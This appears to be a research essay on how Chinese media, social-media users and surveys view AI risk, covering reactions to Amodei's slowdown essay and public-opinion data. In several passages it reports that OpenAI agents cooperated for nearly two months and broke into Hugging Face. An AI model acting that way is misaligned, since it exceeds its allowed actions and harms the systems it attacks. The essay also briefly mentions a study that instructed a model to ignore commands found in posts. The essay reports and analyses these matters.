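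The *Global Times* editorial appeared in Chinese as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'Tech Right' Serves Up a Cold War Script"), and *Beijing Daily* reposted it. The editorial accepts much of Amodei's premise. It describes safety risks and the danger of technology getting out of control (技术失控危机) as 全人类共同面临的全球性难题 ("a global problem that all humanity faces"). It then accuses Amodei of using this problem as cover for a plan to strangle China's AI industry first and negotiate afterwards. The editorial also warns that excluding China would itself raise the "risks of loss of control", according to a Reuters translation in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

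*Global Times* published a longer report a day later, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told them it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. They took much of their case against Amodei from Western sources, quoting doubts about him from the BBC, *The Atlantic* and an American investor. The phrase "Cold War playbook" was also second-hand. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had used it for an earlier essay of his.

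Chinese editors softened Amodei's words about China's political system even while they attacked him. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), quoted him describing China as "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". *Global Times* kept the remark about capabilities but omitted the description of China as autocratic. The news site Guancha (观察者网), in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) ("Brake or No Brake, AI Always Has to Involve China"), summarised the three steps fairly, but changed Amodei's "authoritarian governments" to governments of countries with 不同政治制度 ("different political systems") and called the democracies "so-called" democracies.

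China's foreign ministry was milder than the newspapers. Asked on 14 September about Amodei's essay, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. He did not make clear whether he meant fearmongering about AI or about China. Guancha ended its account of the official Chinese reaction with another spokesperson, Mao Ning, rejecting smears against China, but Mao had spoken on 11 September, the day before Amodei published the essay.

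Reports conflict on what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan wrote that the ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The Associated Press tied the ministry's complaints about American monopoly to a US government advisory, issued a few days earlier, that accused Chinese companies of distillation. The Associated Press account is more likely, because a ministry would normally reserve such language for another government. Stan herself remarked that it was odd to treat a personal blog post as White House policy.

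### What had changed since January

Technology media wrote the friendly summaries in January and state media wrote most of the attacks in September, so the contrast doesn't show that the same editors changed their minds. Nobody has published a count of the September coverage like the one AI Frontiers made of the earlier essays. There are some signs that private outlets had become less friendly. Huxiu ran a long attack on the slowdown proposal, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) found that Huxiu, the technology site 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai gave sympathetic coverage to a DeepSeek researcher's post against Anthropic.

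Anthropic had also made itself better known in Beijing. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips was the biggest controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) close the gap in AI. By then, Anthropic had barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models, wherever they operated. In May 2026, Anthropic published "2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership", which urged the United States and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

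The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* replied to that paper in June, three months before the second essay. Its article, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, accused the company of disparaging Chinese models to make its own look better, using Washington to hinder competitors, and seeking government help with sales abroad. The reporters noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000, and advised the company to cut its prices instead. The article hardly discusses safety. When Amodei returned to the subject in September, Chinese journalists already had an explanation of his motives.

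The timing made matters worse, because Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet on 24 September with AI on the agenda, and the distillation advisory had just come out. AI Frontiers had written in May that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. That may still have been true in September, since the attacks were much more about chips and American power than about what advanced AI would do.

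### The case against the essay

Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times* and one of China's best-known commentators, made a better argument than his old newspaper did. Hu (2026), in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei Wants to Turn the AI Slowdown into a Cage for China's AI"), accepted that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risks, and said that people he respected in Chinese technology circles agreed with Amodei's essay. But he objected that Amodei had openly built a second purpose into the plan, and that Washington would use a slowdown for geopolitical ends whatever Amodei intended.

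A Chinese official who was terrified of losing control of AI could still refuse Amodei's proposal, because it would leave China at a permanent disadvantage in a technology that Amodei himself calls decisive for military power. Amodei wrote that his measures, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". If American models are six months ahead when both countries accept the same speed limit on AI development, Chinese companies will stay six months behind for as long as the limit lasts, and chip controls will push them further back.

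In the article that Huxiu (虎嗅网) ran on 17 September, Li Yuhua (李煜华) compared the proposal to the Hongmen banquet (鸿门宴), a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. If China joined, Li argued, model testing, monitoring of computing power and third-party checks would follow American standards and limit how fast China could catch up. If it stayed away, Americans would say it had rejected responsibility for AI safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, speaking to the Associated Press, asked more gently what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricted China's computing power.

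According to Guancha's summary, Amodei joined the two proposals because he feared that the United States might hold back its own AI, expecting China to do the same, while China carried on. A larger lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken, and strict verification would reveal cheating. Seen this way, the chip controls are part of the safety plan. He held the same position in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which supports coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

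Xiang was wrong to call the plan self-contradictory, since governments often try to strengthen their position before they negotiate. But Amodei explained why the controls would help Americans slow down, and gave China much less reason to do the same. His wording may also have discouraged cooperation. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, cited research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The letter acknowledged that this research concerned public opinion, whereas officials would negotiate a slowdown.

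### Motives and evidence

Many of the Chinese critics focused less on the terms of the offer than on what Anthropic stood to gain. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told *Global Times* that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations, and that this belief raises its valuation. Li attributed motives to players across the industry, saying, for example, that OpenAI wanted a rest from its enormous spending and that Elon Musk wanted time to catch up.

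These motives are plausible, and American critics pointed to similar ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf still agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, and concluded that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. The Chinese critics instead concluded from the same conflict of interest that America was trying to hold China down.

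A warning can be correct whatever its author hopes to gain from it, and other people can check it. The agents' attack in the summer did happen. OpenAI admitted to it and had good reason to wish it hadn't happened. Version 3.0 of the Chinese regulators' own safety framework, published two days after Amodei's essay, warns of similar behaviour. Liu himself told *Global Times* that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

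Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim. Amodei's forecast about the internet rests on his own judgement, and much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is inside the companies. Outside evaluators could in principle settle some of this, so the first step of his plan requires the least trust. That step might still fail to persuade Chinese critics, because Li expects third-party verification to become a tool of American policy.

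Zhang argues that the suspicion also comes from how political analysts in Beijing study American executives. They use company accounts and opinion polls to explain why the executives act as they do, she says, and tend to miss how sincerely the executives hold their beliefs. When she told a Chinese acquaintance with years of experience around AI that Amodei just thought democracies should have the most powerful technology, he found the explanation too simple to be true.

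### Chinese coverage of the rogue agents

The summer's break-in at Hugging Face is a useful comparison because it was an event, with no author whose motives a journalist could question. Chinese outlets still emphasised the national angle. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-source model from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face, Chinese open-source AI helped investigate* (Wu, 2026), a report for the China-focused outlet TechNode, opened with the attention this had brought to Zhipu.

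A *Global Times* report by Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), headlined *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, quoted experts who took the episode as proof that openness and cooperation work better than technological barriers. The headline exaggerated the model's role. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) pointed out that Hugging Face's security team had already contained the intrusion when the model, GLM-5.2, helped with the investigation. The exaggeration did not originate in Chinese media, since Reuters had also described the model as reining in the agent, in a story summarised by China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

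*Science and Technology Daily* took the technical problem more seriously. On 29 August it examined the risks of AI agents that work together, and asked how defenders could spot dangerous behaviour and limit the damage. In June the same newspaper had attributed Anthropic's policy proposals to commercial anxiety. Its journalists evidently saw no conflict between distrusting an American company and worrying about what AI agents might do.

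Hu combined the two attitudes in one column, *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026) ("America Tried Its Best to Suffocate China, Then Suddenly Got a Stitch Itself"). He told his readers that hundreds of agents had cooperated for nearly two months before OpenAI stepped in, and that AI was showing signs of betraying humanity. He blamed this on how Americans build AI. He described American AI as a huge brain without a body, like a clever narcissist who sits at home with nothing to do and starts making trouble. He wrote that Chinese AI grows up healthy because it has work in factories, banks and hospitals.

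This theory has no evidence behind it. A model that works in a bank has more opportunities to do harm than one that sits idle, and the agents in the summer incident were working on a task when they misbehaved. Hu also exaggerated the warning. He reported Amodei as saying that AI's self-improvement had already begun to get out of control (已经开始失控). Amodei had written that self-improvement was starting, and that it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" if left unchecked.

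Hu's next column undermines the theory a little, because it describes people in China taking precautions against an AI agent they use themselves. He mentions that nearly everyone he knows who uses OpenClaw, which Chinese users call "the lobster" (龙虾), has put it on a separate computer so that it can't steal their bank passwords. In the same column he dismisses as nonsense the idea that Chinese open-source models carry a greater risk of loss of control than closed American ones. Chinese regulators were more cautious in their framework, published the same day, which warns about open models but doesn't say which country's are riskier.

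### What systematic studies could add

Examples like these don't show how often Chinese journalists told each story. Researchers can measure this by sorting a large number of articles by frame. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, did so for 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They used software to label the situation that each sentence about AI described. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for instance, the software would label the situation a "Warning", the artists the speaker and the images the topic.

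Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the release, and the articles linked AI more closely with danger. The sites were American, British and Indian, so the study doesn't show whether Chinese newspapers changed in the same way. It also found that the vast majority of earlier research on AI news had covered only American or British sources. Claims that the Chinese press is calmer about AI than the American press therefore rest mostly on examples, which are easy to pick for either side.

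The same method could test the pattern in the 2026 coverage. If Chinese newspapers mostly treat loss of control as an American problem, the speakers and the companies at fault in their "Warning" sentences should usually be American. But American companies build many of the most advanced models, so an American newspaper would also name them often, and researchers would need to allow for that. They would need to search for more than one spelling of Amodei's name, because Chinese outlets use at least two (阿莫迪 and 阿莫代伊), and Hu used one on one day and the other the next. They would also need to compare translations with the originals, because software that labels sentences would miss any that an editor had removed.

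## What users write on Weibo, Zhihu and other platforms

Users of Chinese social media write about AI mostly in connection with work, school and fake content. A small share of their posts express fear that machines could escape human control or replace humanity. An essay that topped Zhihu's hot list in September 2026 warned instead that a few companies would own the best AI and keep it from everyone else.

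### WeChat and Zhihu before ChatGPT

Mao and Shi-Kupfer collected WeChat articles and Zhihu posts up to 2020. They also recorded whether each writer saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, what worried the writer, and what the writer wanted done.

| Writer's view of AI | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a risk | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Both risk and opportunity | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Mainly beneficial | 7.1% | 19.4% |
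| No assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% |

Among writers who took a position, similar shares on Zhihu (41%) and WeChat (38%) saw mainly risks, but Zhihu users were about twice as likely to see mainly benefits (21% compared with 10%). Zhihu users look much more worried than WeChat authors when all writers are counted, mostly because many of the WeChat articles were academic papers that took no position.

On WeChat, responsibility for harm made up 18.1% of concerns, privacy 16.5% and bias 16.1%. None of these reached 5% on Zhihu, where users wrote more about unemployment. WeChat authors took most of their examples of biased AI from abroad, such as an Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men. The only Chinese examples were commercial platforms that charged some customers more than others.

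Mao and Shi-Kupfer's figures don't clearly support their conclusion that Zhihu users put more emphasis on the future of humanity. "Concerns for humanity" made up 9.1% of the total on Zhihu and 10.3% on WeChat. The 9.1% may be a misprint, because the article ranks jobs second on Zhihu with 11.7% but mentions no concern with a larger share. The category is also broad, covering both machines that surpass and threaten people, a common subject on Zhihu before 2018, and the fear that patients and pupils will lose human contact.

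Users also disagreed about who should deal with the risks. On WeChat, 31.2% of recommendations were for the state to set laws and standards. On Zhihu, the most common recommendation, at 28.3%, was for people to improve themselves and adapt. One user suggested learning some programming, and quoted Sun Tzu on knowing yourself and your enemy. However, few Zhihu users recommended anything. The percentages fit a total of 53 recommendations, 15 of them for self-improvement and adaptation.

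Some of the contrast between the platforms may also come from differences in how the researchers coded posts. They compared their coding on 20 items from each platform, then apparently coded one platform each. If one of them was quicker to label a post "risk", this would look like a difference between WeChat and Zhihu.

### Satire and anger on Weibo

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers began using software to sort far more Weibo posts than they could by hand. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) compared posts from before and after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Searches for "AI" and its Chinese equivalent each returned more than 50,000 posts. The software rated most of them neutral, though a larger share were positive or negative after the release. The researchers suggested fear of unemployment and loss of privacy as reasons for the negative posts, but sentiment scores measure only tone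 and can't confirm this.

In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang Bei (2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions wrote mainly about complying with the rules. Ordinary users used satire, outrage and anxiety to argue about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of a creative work. Zhang Bei identified eight emotions using an extended version of a standard list that links words to feelings. Such lists detect anger better than satire, because satire can use positive words to criticise.

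According to Zhang Bei, posts with existential or justice-related concerns received up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts that followed official policy. This difference may come from the type of account, since celebrities usually get more likes than government offices whatever they write about AI. On Weibo, a gold V marks an individual with a large audience and a blue V marks an organisation. Zhang Bei also reports that "Gold V" accounts averaged 117.95 likes per post and "Blue V" accounts 16.09, which is the same ratio of 7.3.

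The most successful campaign in the study was about cheating. Posts under the hashtag #AICheating drew 2.3 billion views, about four times the number of Weibo's monthly users, so many people must have seen the hashtag repeatedly. Zhang Bei credits the posts with contributing to national reforms on academic integrity in 2024. Officials plausibly noticed the campaign, as they noticed the anger over Megvii's classroom cameras, but the timing alone doesn't show how much it contributed to the reforms.

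### Nearly 600,000 posts

The largest study is *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, by Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026). They used 18 search terms to collect 595,403 different Weibo posts dated from January 2023 to 1 September 2024. They looked for posts about AI's effects on society, leaving out advertisements, tutorials, product news and entertainment with no clear social consequence. One program flagged 203,657 posts as possibly relevant, and a DeepSeek language model then assigned 152,485 of these to one or more of 12 topics.

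Work and productivity was the most common topic, appearing in 37.33% of the posts, followed by imagined futures for people and AI (15.11%), creative work and originality (14.37%), misinformation and deepfakes (13.35%), regulation (11.92%) and education (11.33%). Long-term and existential risk, a separate topic, was not among these six.

| Topic | Posts with a negative stance |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 83.0% |
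| Fairness and ethical responsibility | 67.6% |
| Privacy and data security | 63.8% |
| Long-term and existential risk | 62.2% |
| Credibility and transparency | 57.3% |

Nearly 38% of posts about existential risk were not negative. Some users may have passed on a scientist's warning without comment, which would count as neutral, or made fun of it. Users were angrier about deepfakes, perhaps because they had already seen some. Posts about imagined futures were the most likely to be positive, at 33.8%, so people who wrote about the distant future of AI were often looking forward to it.

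Over the 20 months, the share of posts about work fell by about 8 percentage points, while education rose by nearly 7 and emotional interaction with AI by 4. After adjusting for changes in topics and search terms, Lai and colleagues estimated that the share of negative posts rose by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval −1.82 to 2.47). They found no sign that Weibo users were becoming more negative or more positive about AI.

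The data end more than four months before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made Chinese AI famous around the world, and almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Users who called loss of control science fiction in 2023 may have changed their minds since.

### How many posts the software missed

Lai and colleagues tested the first program on 280 posts that people had labelled. They reported an accuracy of 0.843, a precision of 0.710 (the share of flagged posts that were relevant) and a recall of 0.795 (the share of relevant posts that the program flagged). Only one set of post counts fits all three figures.

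| | Relevant, according to people | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the program | 66 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 170 |

If the program did equally well on the full collection, about 144,600 of the 203,657 flagged posts were relevant (203,657 × 0.710) and about 59,000 were flagged wrongly. The collection would then have contained about 182,000 relevant posts (144,600 ÷ 0.795), of which the program missed around 37,000. The language model later removed about 51,000 posts, which would have eliminated most of the false alarms, but it was not given the posts that the program had missed.

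These estimates are rough because the test included only 93 flagged posts. The true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, which would mean that 124,000 to 161,000 of the posts flagged in the whole collection are relevant. The test posts also came from a labelled set that included some posts chosen because an earlier version of the program had found them difficult. The test posts don't seem very unusual, though, since the program flagged 33% of them and 34% of the whole collection.

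Missed posts could not change the finding that work was the largest topic, but they could change the measured share of a small topic. Suppose that 5% of the 152,485 posts were about existential risk, but 15% of the missed posts were, because people often raise the subject in jokes or remarks about films that the program took for entertainment. The true share would then be about 7% rather than 5%.

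The language model's misjudgments of stance are another source of error in the 62.2% figure. Lai and colleagues compared the model's judgments with people's on 200 posts, and the two agreed on the stance of 80% of them. If those 200 posts were spread evenly over the study's 13 categories, only about 15 would be on existential risk, too few to show how well the model judged that topic.

### What the same study asked people directly

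Lai and colleagues analysed the posts as background to a survey about trust, which they ran through Tencent's questionnaire service in December 2025. The 934 respondents were 29 years old on average, and two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. They rated statements about generative AI, and the researchers kept ten of them. Three were about whether the AI works well, four about whether it seems caring and socially skilled, and three about whether the respondent would trust it more if it explained itself or gave sources.

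People who used AI more often and for more purposes scored higher on trust. Trust was even more strongly linked to how well people thought they understood AI. But the total score is hard to interpret, because someone who deeply distrusts AI today can raise their score by agreeing that "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer conditional statements like this one differently from the others.

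None of the ten statements is about whether people could stop or correct an AI system. The researchers also reported no discussion of this in 68 short interviews at a high school, where students and teachers talked mostly about accuracy. They were happy to use AI for fiction or rough drafts, but wanted sources or a human check for news and specialist knowledge. One participant distrusted AI because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission, a reason unrelated to whether people can control it.

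### Liu Shengyu's post

Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels (算子), the small programs that make a model's calculations run quickly on chips. In mid-September 2026, he published an essay called 我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天 ("I Have to Bury My Talent in Yesterday") on his WeChat account. It drew more than 100,000 reads and reached the top of Zhihu's hot list, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议 回应称不代表公司立场* (2026).

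Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he did within six months to a year. Every improvement he made would speed up the models that were going to replace him. He kept working partly because he loved the work, which he compared to a video game, and partly because other companies would build such models even if he stopped. He wrote that if a revolution had to sweep him away, he wanted to be the one who carried it out.

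Near the end, Liu asked who would benefit. In Irene Zhang's translation, he expected society to move towards either communism or the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a city dominated by corporations. Under communism, AI would raise everyone's standard of living. In the *Cyberpunk* future, a few technology companies would control most resources, and a tiny minority would use the best AI while everyone else had feeble versions. Liu didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to prevent this. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

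The Hitler comparison is offensive, as Irene Zhang points out, but Liu's argument doesn't depend on it. If AI becomes the main source of wealth and power, the companies that own the best models can decide who gets a share. No single engineer or company can stop the technology because of competition, but each can still influence how widely it spreads. Liu concluded that companies should supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and gave this as his reason for staying at DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. Exclusion is already a practical problem for Chinese engineers, since Anthropic refuses to serve majority Chinese-owned companies.

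Liu and Amodei both describe a race in which developers keep going because their rivals will. Amodei wants the rivals to agree on a slower pace, whereas Liu takes the race as given. The common Chinese objection to a slowdown is that it protects the leader and is suicide for those trying to catch up (减速对领跑者是保护，对追赶者是自杀), as the technology outlet 字母榜 put it in *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*.

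Cheap open models would let more people use powerful AI, but would not by themselves make that AI easier to control. Chinese regulators warn that users can strip the safety mechanisms from such models. Open release also leaves some of the inequality in place, because very large models need expensive chips to run and a company that gives its models away can later stop. 字母榜 also noted that Liu's ideals fit DeepSeek's business model perfectly.

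### How readers replied

Irene Zhang found the replies on Zhihu, on Xiaohongshu and under the essay "overwhelmingly supportive". Users praised DeepSeek's commitment to sharing AI widely and dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or "barely human". She thinks Chinese technologists, who long felt they shared the hopes of their American counterparts, are starting to see only hostility to China behind American talk of AI risk.

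Liu gives examples of replies but doesn't count them, so they can't show how common this view is among Chinese engineers. People who agree with an essay are more likely to comment on it, and the owner of a WeChat account can choose which comments other readers see. The replies on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu are better evidence because Liu did not control those pages.

News sites made the essay look more like an attack on Anthropic than Liu had intended. Guancha asked in a headline whether it was a counterattack, and the web portal 网易 (NetEase) carried the article as *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026). The article quoted one commenter who said that Chinese AI had begun to hit back, through an engineer rather than the public relations department. Another admired a man who sat up at two in the morning thinking about how to pass on the flame.

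Liu complained in a follow-up note, republished by Huxiu, that readers had missed the point. He said he had wanted to say goodbye to the years when he wrote kernels by hand, and that the passage about Anthropic and communism was a digression and did not represent his company's position. He still hoped that companies committed to openness would build the most powerful AI first. Readers had responded most strongly to the digression, so their replies may reflect their own concerns more than the essay.

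### An older fear of AI's owners

Chinese users made similar arguments long before Anthropic was famous. In 2019 posts that Mao and Shi-Kupfer collected, a Zhihu user warned that a few powerful actors could use AI to "squeeze the interests of the majority of people". Another used Marxist theory to sketch two futures much like Liu's. In one, capitalists survive and hold AI back to protect their markets, because unemployed workers can't buy goods. In the other, everyone owns the means of production and AI could end wage labour.

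Intellectuals developed the idea after DeepSeek's success. The ChinAI newsletter's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* translated an essay from *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal popular with Chinese liberal intellectuals. The essay presented DeepSeek as a challenge to America's monopolistic technology companies. The newsletter's editor found some of the essay's comparisons crude.

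Anthropic gave the argument a more practical basis in early 2026, when it said it had traced use of its models to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a Guancha column that called this "the most powerful advertisement for open-source AI". A company that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send its questions to a supplier. The Guancha article on Liu said some American companies had similar worries, citing reports that Nvidia and Palantir were restricting their employees' use of Anthropic's models.

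People in China can safely publish this argument about American companies, but applying it to the Chinese state is riskier. The popularity of Liu's passage is good evidence that many users dislike the idea of a few American companies owning the best AI, but little evidence of whether they would trust their own government with it.

### Silicon bodies and whale girls

When Zhihu users in the 2021 study wrote about AI as a threat to humanity, they often referred to *The Matrix*, *Black Mirror* and other foreign films and series. Science fiction could also make the end of humanity as we know it sound attractive. One user wrote in 2014 that he wasn't afraid of AI, because flesh and blood were too fragile and civilisation would probably have to move "from carbon-based to silicon-based" to survive over 100,000 years. A researcher counting posts about existential risk might include this one, although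 he was describing a hope.

Liu used an image from robot cartoons to describe the engineer's future, writing that he would have to become a "mecha pilot" (机甲驾驶员) who steers AI agents. In this image, a person is still in charge, though of something much stronger than he is.

Younger users have turned DeepSeek into a cast of characters. 钛媒体's *当DeepSeek成为一种亚文化* ("When DeepSeek Becomes a Subculture"), from October 2026, describes the "whale girl" (鲸鱼娘), a lovable freeloader in a maid's uniform who uses up computing resources and does little work. She is named after the company's logo. "Teacher D" (D老师) is a gentle, devoted man in a suit. The jokes are about poor service and affection, though the people who make them may still worry about DeepSeek.

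### Deletion, search terms and bots

Lai and colleagues collected the Weibo posts after the event, so their data can't include anything that moderators or users had already deleted. Deletion may also distort the engagement figures, because moderators become more likely to notice an angry post as it spreads. Users who want to avoid deletion can write in ways that software can't interpret. Gu and Heemsbergen, in *The Ambivalent Governance of Platformed Chinese Feminism Under Censorship*, studied 89,597 comments on a Weibo account about a sexual assault case and argued that emojis may get past both the censors and the researchers' algorithms.

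In a rare visible example of caution, Liu broke off his essay's description of communism, saying he feared the post would otherwise not pass review. He later complained that some readers had built a story about censorship from this brief remark. The essay was still online on 18 September.

A study's search terms determine which conversations it can find. A burst of posts about deepfakes in late August 2024 changed the mix of topics in Lai and colleagues' data so much that they repeated their analysis without it. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) combined the names of AI models with words such as "metaphysics" and "choice" to find posts on Xiaohongshu and Weibo. The researchers discarded 340 irrelevant posts, about a quarter of what they had collected, and kept 1,045. Those posts suggest that a search for "AI risk" could miss relevant material, because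 someone who asks DeepSeek to tell her fortune may be handing over a decision to a machine but is unlikely to use that term.

*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of posts about AI companions as new national rules arrived, tried to avoid this problem. The researchers told a language model to judge the full meaning of each post, including its pictures, and to keep doubtful cases. This catches more relevant posts but leaves more irrelevant ones to remove later. They also told the model to ignore any commands in the posts, since people who write about chatbots often paste in their prompts.

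Another difficulty is that some "users" are machines. Weibo runs its own chatbot, Comment Robert (评论罗伯特), which replies to people's posts, and *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined how users deal with it. By September 2026, the media outlet 刺猬公社 was telling readers in *当AI学会抬杠，人类做喷子都需要门槛了* ("Now That AI Has Learned to Argue, Even Trolling Has an Entry Barrier for Humans") that Weibo had already distilled them into a "virtual contrarian" (虚拟杠精). People now also suspect human writers of using AI. Some of Liu's readers asked which prompt had produced his essay, and he replied that he had written it himself.

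Researchers could remove some of this material if they knew which account had written each post. Lai and colleagues had only nicknames, which users can change, so they couldn't reliably tell whether a hundred worried posts came from a hundred people or from one account.

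## What surveys, interviews and experiments find

Most people in mainland China tell pollsters that AI brings more good than harm, and many of them also say they worry about it. Pollsters have seldom asked them about extinction or superintelligence. The most detailed answers on those subjects come from students at two elite universities in 2024.

### Three polls and three levels of enthusiasm

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, takes many of its international figures from Ipsos, which also produced the 85% result for spring 2026. The report uses the previous year's survey, for which Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Zilan Qian notes in her essay for Asterisk that more than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", compared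 with fewer than 45% of Americans.

The Chinese share had risen nine points since 2022, when Ipsos put it at 78%. The Stanford and Ipsos figures therefore come from the same series and don't independently confirm each other.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a separate survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Qian credits it to the University of Queensland. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* article by Vivian Wang that gives the survey's results for China and the United States. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports a third poll, by the public relations firm Edelman.

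| Survey | Respondents' view | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Edelman, 2025 | They embrace greater use of AI | 54% | 17% |

China leads by at least 34 points on every question, but the Chinese figure falls by about 30 points from the first question to the third. The wording probably explains part of the drop, because agreeing that AI products have benefits takes less commitment than wanting more AI. Some people also agree with almost any statement a pollster offers, which inflates agreement on questions like the one from Ipsos.

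Respondents in China also gave positive answers to other questions in the Ipsos survey. China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people who said AI products excited them, and in both countries fewer than half said the products made them nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all countries. Stanford also charted a question that made people choose between advancing science and protecting industries through regulation, but the 19 countries in the chart don't include China.

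### Optimists who worry

Optimism about AI is weak evidence that people are unconcerned. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of Chinese survey results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that only 10% of respondents believed the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, yet 67% were concerned about negative outcomes.

If 69% thought the benefits were greater and 67% were concerned, at least 36% of the sample must have held both views (69 + 67 − 100). That is more than half of those who thought the benefits were greater.

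Many of these worries came from experience. Fifty-one per cent of the Chinese respondents had suffered or seen some harm from AI, and 62% had encountered inaccurate results. Seventy per cent were unsure whether they could trust what they read online, because AI might have written it, and 86% wanted laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation.

Respondents were also fairly satisfied with the authorities. Sixty-nine per cent said current safeguards were sufficient, and 63% said AI needed regulation. At least 32% said both, perhaps because they thought China already had the regulation it needed. But only 49% knew of any Chinese rules on AI, so some of those who called the safeguards sufficient didn't know of any.

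### People whom online panels miss

The Melbourne survey was online, like the one by Ipsos, and Stanford warns of the same bias towards urban and educated people. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. Such adjustments help only if people on the panel think like people of the same age and education outside it.

Suppose a panel fairly represents 70% of Chinese adults and misses the other 30%. If 85% of the people it reaches see more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure could be anywhere from about 60%, if none of the others agree, to about 90%, if all do. Even 60% would be well above the American result, so the panels' bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the countries.

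*Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding and colleagues, 2026) used better data, from a national survey by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. Interviewers visited homes in 314 urban and rural communities between October 2024 and February 2025. The organisers chose places at random, giving larger ones a greater chance, and obtained 10,294 usable interviews with people aged 18 to 70.

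On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated six statements about the benefits of AI and eight about its risks, such as job losses, invasion of privacy and biased algorithms. The averages were 4.97 for benefits and 4.50 for risks, both above the midpoint of 4. These respondents seem much more measured than those in the online polls, although the questions are too different for a direct comparison.

Ding and colleagues call this combination "vigilant trust", meaning that people are open to AI but watch for harm. Respondents who were generally more willing to rely on automated systems saw slightly more benefit and slightly more risk. Those who believed such systems act in people's interests saw less risk.

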